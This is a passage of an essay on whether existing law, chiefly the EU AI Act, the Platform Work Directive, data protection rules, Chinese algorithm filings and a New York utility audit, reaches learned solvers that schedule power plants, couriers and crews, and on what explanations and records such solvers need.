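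The most serious gap is in the fourth row. Tirupati and Fu cite a principle from the US standards institute that an AI system should identify cases where it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable answer. Flagging these cases is probably more useful to a dispatcher than explaining how the model works, because it shows which schedules to check in the few minutes available.

Some of the necessary tools already exist. A hybrid solver that calculates a lower bound on cost could show the dispatcher that a schedule costs at most 0.4 percent more than the cheapest possible one. It could also flag that today's demand is outside the range used in training. The dispatcher can understand both messages without understanding the neural network, and an auditor can check them.

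Even a correct message could still mislead. "At most 0.4 percent" refers only to the formulation, so dispatchers would see the same reassuring figure on a day when plant A had a leaking valve. An experiment should therefore include schedules that are nearly optimal on paper but wrong because of something only the dispatcher knows. If dispatchers who saw the figure missed more of these schedules than dispatchers who didn't, the company would need to change the display or leave the figure out.

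## Does existing law reach learned optimizers?

A company could adopt every practice described so far without any law requiring it to. On the European Commission's current reading, the strict rules in the European Union's AI Act probably don't cover most software that schedules power plants, even though the Act is a general law on AI and lists critical infrastructure as a sensitive area. Laws on platform work, data protection and electricity markets apply to more scheduling software, usually regardless of whether the solver is learned.

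### Is a learned solver an "AI system"?

The Act covers only "AI systems", which are roughly machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) use inference to distinguish AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. By that test, a learned solver would seem to be an AI system and a classical solver would not, but other parts of the guidelines cast doubt on both conclusions.

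Paragraphs 41 to 45 exclude systems that improve mathematical optimization, including models that speed up a solver through "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". The Commission reasons that such models can infer, but only in a narrow way that doesn't go beyond "basic data processing". Paragraph 44 gives the example of a satellite operator whose machine-learning models predict network traffic and help divide power and bandwidth among transponders, about as well as established methods do. A learned scheduler for power plants does something close to this.

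Paragraph 39, however, lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. Mixed-integer programming is such a method, so a classical solver that uses it might count as AI. Paragraph 48 supports the opposite conclusion because it excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves using hand-written rules. Read literally, the guidelines could make a classical solver an AI system and exclude the learned model that speeds it up, which the Commission is unlikely to have intended.

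The answer seems to differ for the three types of learned solver.

The argument for falling outside the Act is strongest for **a model that guides a classical solver**. It is strong if the model only suggests a starting point, and weaker if the model can fix plant A's status and so change the schedule. Paragraph 45 similarly distinguishes adjustments that improve computing performance from adjustments to how a system makes decisions. The delivery software described earlier uses reinforcement learning to change the weights on competing goals. That seems to adjust how the system makes decisions, even though the learned part never assigns an order.

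**A solution proxy** is the hardest case to classify. It approximates an established method, as the satellite system does. But a proxy trained on solved cases is also a standard example of supervised learning, which the guidelines describe as an AI technique, and its output is a complete set of decisions. Whether it is excluded may depend on paragraph 42's condition that the excluded models approximate parts of an optimization problem "while maintaining performance". The proxies described earlier maintain performance on average but not in their worst cases, and the guidelines don't specify which counts. The argument for excluding a hybrid that sends its bad cases to a classical solver would be stronger.

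**A policy trained by reinforcement learning** is probably an AI system. Paragraph 37 covers reinforcement learning, with examples including a robot arm and the performance of autonomous vehicles. The exclusion is mainly for models that make an optimization method more efficient, whereas a policy that decides hour by hour when to start plant A replaces the method. This counts against the argument a company could make that its policy merely approximates an optimizer.

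The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, so a company can't settle the question by labeling its software a "heuristic".

### Why most schedulers are not "high-risk"

Even if a solver is an AI system, the Act requires little unless the system is also "high-risk". One high-risk category is safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how the European Commission interprets this category.

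The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by reducing the risk of physical harm to people or property. The Commission excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", including those that improve efficiency or reduce cost. A solver that selects plant A because it is 10 dollars cheaper is therefore not high-risk, even if it schedules a large grid.

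The draft's examples show where the Commission draws the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Analyzing traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check |
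| Guarding a grid site with cameras and radar | Forecasting electricity demand to optimize the grid |

The two examples in the middle row are hard to tell apart because a person who checks an anomaly is often deciding about stability.

The most revealing example is a system that forecasts mismatches between electricity supply and demand on the grid, perhaps for each 15-minute period. A person supervises it, but its forecasts also influence companies in the market. The Commission accepts that an error could lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk because the system has no "direct link" to the potential harm. A scheduling solver is closer to the equipment because its output is the dispatch itself, but a company could argue that its solver has no direct link to harm either.

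The draft doesn't clearly cover a solver that both minimizes cost and enforces safety limits. Grid operators usually require a schedule that would survive the sudden loss of a major plant or line. In the two-plant example, such a limit might keep plant B idling in case A fails. The solver then minimizes cost and protects the supply at the same time. The operator could reply that separate equipment disconnects overloaded lines regardless of the schedule, and assessors following the draft would consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

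A learned policy that switches grid equipment on its own would be more likely to qualify as high-risk, by analogy with the traffic lights. Having a dispatcher approve its actions wouldn't change this, because classification under the draft depends on a system's purpose, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement.

Whether the system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. An EU country must have designated the organization using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience, so the same solver could be high-risk at a national grid operator and not at a small power supplier. A designated company doesn't have to tell its vendor about its status, but it can use their contract to require the vendor to meet the high-risk rules.

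Railways and airlines aren't on this list. According to the draft, AI in rail systems or civil aviation might instead be high-risk through EU product safety law. But the AI Act leaves most of the requirements for those two sectors to their own legislation.

### A draft, a deadline and two missing rights

According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation on the draft ran until July 23, 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines even though they aren't binding, so the final wording will matter a great deal.

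There is still time to change the AI Act before its high-risk rules apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, explains that after a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The technical standards are also late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, so auditors had no official standard for testing a learned solver's accuracy or human oversight.

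The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when its rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A classical solver might go years without such a change. It is unclear whether retraining a model every night counts as a significant change.

Suppose the final guidelines did make a grid solver high-risk. The vendor and the operator would then have duties such as managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. The people affected would gain much less, because critical infrastructure is exempt from two of the Act's main protections for them:

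- **The rights assessment.** Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, as the text at ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* shows. The same sentence makes an exception for critical infrastructure.
- **The right to an explanation.** Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. It makes the same exception.

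A household that loses power because a learned solver recommended load shedding couldn't use the AI Act to demand an explanation. Anyone who wants companies to explain their schedules will have to rely on other laws.

### Stronger rules when software schedules people

The AI Act is stricter when software schedules workers. Its high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behavior or personal traits, and the right to an explanation applies to these systems. A ride-hailing solver that uses only distance may not be high-risk, but one that favors drivers with high acceptance rates probably is. A company couldn't easily avoid these rules by separating the learned predictions from a classical matching step. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems that jointly shape an individual decision count as one system, and the Commission says it will assess "split architectures"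 as a whole. But the draft doesn't directly address systems that combine a learned part with a classical one.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize work through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It applies to automated systems that make or support decisions with a significant effect on the people doing the work, including their access to assignments, earnings and working time. The definition of these systems doesn't mention machine learning, so the directive covers a classical dispatch solver as well as a learned one. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law.

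Under the directive, a platform has to:

- tell workers which main parameters its system uses and how important each one is
- explain a decision when a worker asks, and provide a person to discuss it with
- review a disputed decision and reply within two weeks
- have a human decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account
- evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

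This combines several of the five views, since it requires explanations, human decisions and a regular review. It suits a classical solver better, because a planner can read the weights in the formulation. With a learned solver, the platform may have to use feature attribution to estimate each parameter's importance, so a courier could receive a clear explanation that doesn't accurately describe how the solver made its decision.

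The directive wouldn't have helped IndiGo's pilots or Southwest's crews, even in Europe, because an ordinary airline isn't a digital labor platform.

Italy's data protection authority was already acting against delivery platforms before either law took effect. In 2021, it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, 2.6 million euros. It found that Foodinho hadn't adequately told its riders how the system worked and hadn't ensured that its ratings were accurate and fair. Those ratings affected which riders could book the best working hours. The authority also objected that riders had no proper way to contest a decision or have a person intervene. It fined Deliveroo's Italian company 2.5 million euros the same year, partly for similar reasons, and fined Foodinho another 5 million euros in 2024.

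These decisions are the best evidence that existing law can reach scheduling software. The authority applied the EU's general data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, without having to decide whether the software was learned. But the second Foodinho fine suggests that the first one didn't solve the problem. Data protection law also covers only individuals' personal data. Plant B's owner is a company complaining about offers and start-up costs, so it would have to rely on the electricity market's rules.

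### China's filings and Europe's aviation proposals

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, explicitly cover algorithms for "dispatch and decision-making". Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file details, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, with the internet regulator within 10 working days of launching. The regulator publishes part of each filing. A separate article requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest.

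A filing gives the regulator a record and someone to question, which is part of what Bovens means by accountability. But a self-assessment is weaker than the certificates that electricity markets in Western Australia and Ireland have required, since no independent auditor tests the software. The rules apply to internet services, so they would probably cover a food delivery solver but not one that schedules power plants.

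Aviation regulators have paid more attention to the person using the software. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes "operational explainability" as giving users understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI.

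The emphasis on timing and detail fits what air traffic controllers asked for in the TAPAS trials. A regulator could apply this standard by testing a display with working controllers, as those trials did. However, the concept paper covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later, so it didn't extend to policies like the one in TAPAS that proposed course changes. Airline crew rosters may also be outside these requirements unless the regulator treats rostering software as part of a safety-related system.

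### New York asks utilities what they use

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gave utilities 60 days to submit an inventory of every use of AI in their operations and their AI policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the regulator will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The regulator's concerns include bias, lack of transparency, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which is close to the problem of distribution shift.

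The order's definition of AI is much broader than the EU's. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Even a classical solver choosing between plants A and B fits that description, but utilities may not report their classical solvers. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must say what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and a mixed-integer programming package is neither. According to the same article, utilities will have to report twice a year, which should reveal when one replaces an old solver with a learned one.

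The audit's main limitation is that it examines inventories and procedures, not schedules. The order applies to utilities, but the New York Independent System Operator, which answers mainly to federal regulators, runs the state's day-ahead electricity market. The inventory may therefore omit the most important scheduling software in the state. So far, attention has gone mostly to uses in inspections, outage prediction and customer service.

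An inventory is still a sensible first step, because a regulator can't ask about a solver it doesn't know exists. It may also show whether utilities can answer follow-up questions. In October 2026, an expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgment, and the article covers AI in utilities generally, including demand forecasting and maintenance. If the expert is right, many utilities would fail the simplest requirement, which is to save the inputs, the software version and the result.

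### Do sector rules already cover the problem?

One side of the debate holds that existing law already reaches learned optimizers. Rules for electricity markets, airlines and grid reliability generally apply to the operator whatever software it uses. The US airline refund rule, for instance, applies whether a person, a classical solver or a neural network assigned the crew. Under Western Australia's electricity market rules, a retrained model would often count as a new software version, so it would need its own certificate, and the operator would have to keep its results reproducible. Nobody would have to amend the rules or decide whether the model was AI.

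Supporters of this position could add that a general AI law is poorly suited to regulating these optimizers, whereas an electricity regulator already knows what unit commitment is. The Commission's officials had to write one definition for hiring software, chatbots and power grids, and their guidelines list optimization both as an AI technique and as an exclusion.

Others argue that these rules leave a gap. *AI Act*, the European Commission's general page on the law, describes existing legislation as "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI, partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The claim is general, and the page's examples are hiring and public benefits rather than scheduling. The Commission's own draft guidelines also weaken the claim, since they would leave most grid optimization to the existing rules.

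An article in Utility Dive describes an AI tool for power grid security monitoring that might reduce 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts. The article argues that most utilities couldn't tell an auditor why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, although a reliability standard may require them to show that the dismissals were appropriate. This is a gap in compliance rather than in the law, because the standard already applies and the utility lacks the records to show that it complied. A scheduling operator could have the same problem if it retrained a proxy every night and kept only the latest version.

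The argument that sector rules already cover learned optimizers seems stronger where the law requires certified software and reproducible results. Even there, regulators would need new tests, because auditors' experience is with classical solvers. The case for a legal gap is stronger where no such rules exist, since a utility may have no duty to keep an old model and a household may have no right to an explanation. Sector rules also do little about a solver that keeps favoring the same plant when the options are nearly tied.

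### What ruling or guidance would decide it

In Europe, the most useful document would be the final version of the high-risk guidelines. The Commission could include an example of a learned solver that schedules power plants under reliability limits and state whether enforcing those limits makes it a safety component. If the final guidelines keep the exclusion for optimization and the grid-imbalance example, most learned schedulers on power grids will remain outside the high-risk rules. The rules would cover many of them if the Commission instead decided that a solver is a safety component whenever its schedule determines how much reserve the grid has.

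The Court of Justice could settle the definition of an AI system. It would mainly have to decide whether a model that outputs a complete schedule is merely approximating an established method. Such a case is more likely to involve a delivery platform than a grid operator. Once the high-risk rules apply, a courier who lost work could demand an explanation under Article 86, and the platform could respond that its solver isn't an AI system. A grid operator has little reason to dispute the definition if its solver wouldn't be high-risk anyway.

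Outside the EU, a sector regulator could resolve much of the uncertainty with a short ruling that a retrained model is a new software version. The ruling would need to specify how long the operator must keep the old model and which tests the new one must pass. New York's regulator could find out whether it needs such a ruling by choosing one past decision from a utility's inventory and asking the utility to reproduce it.
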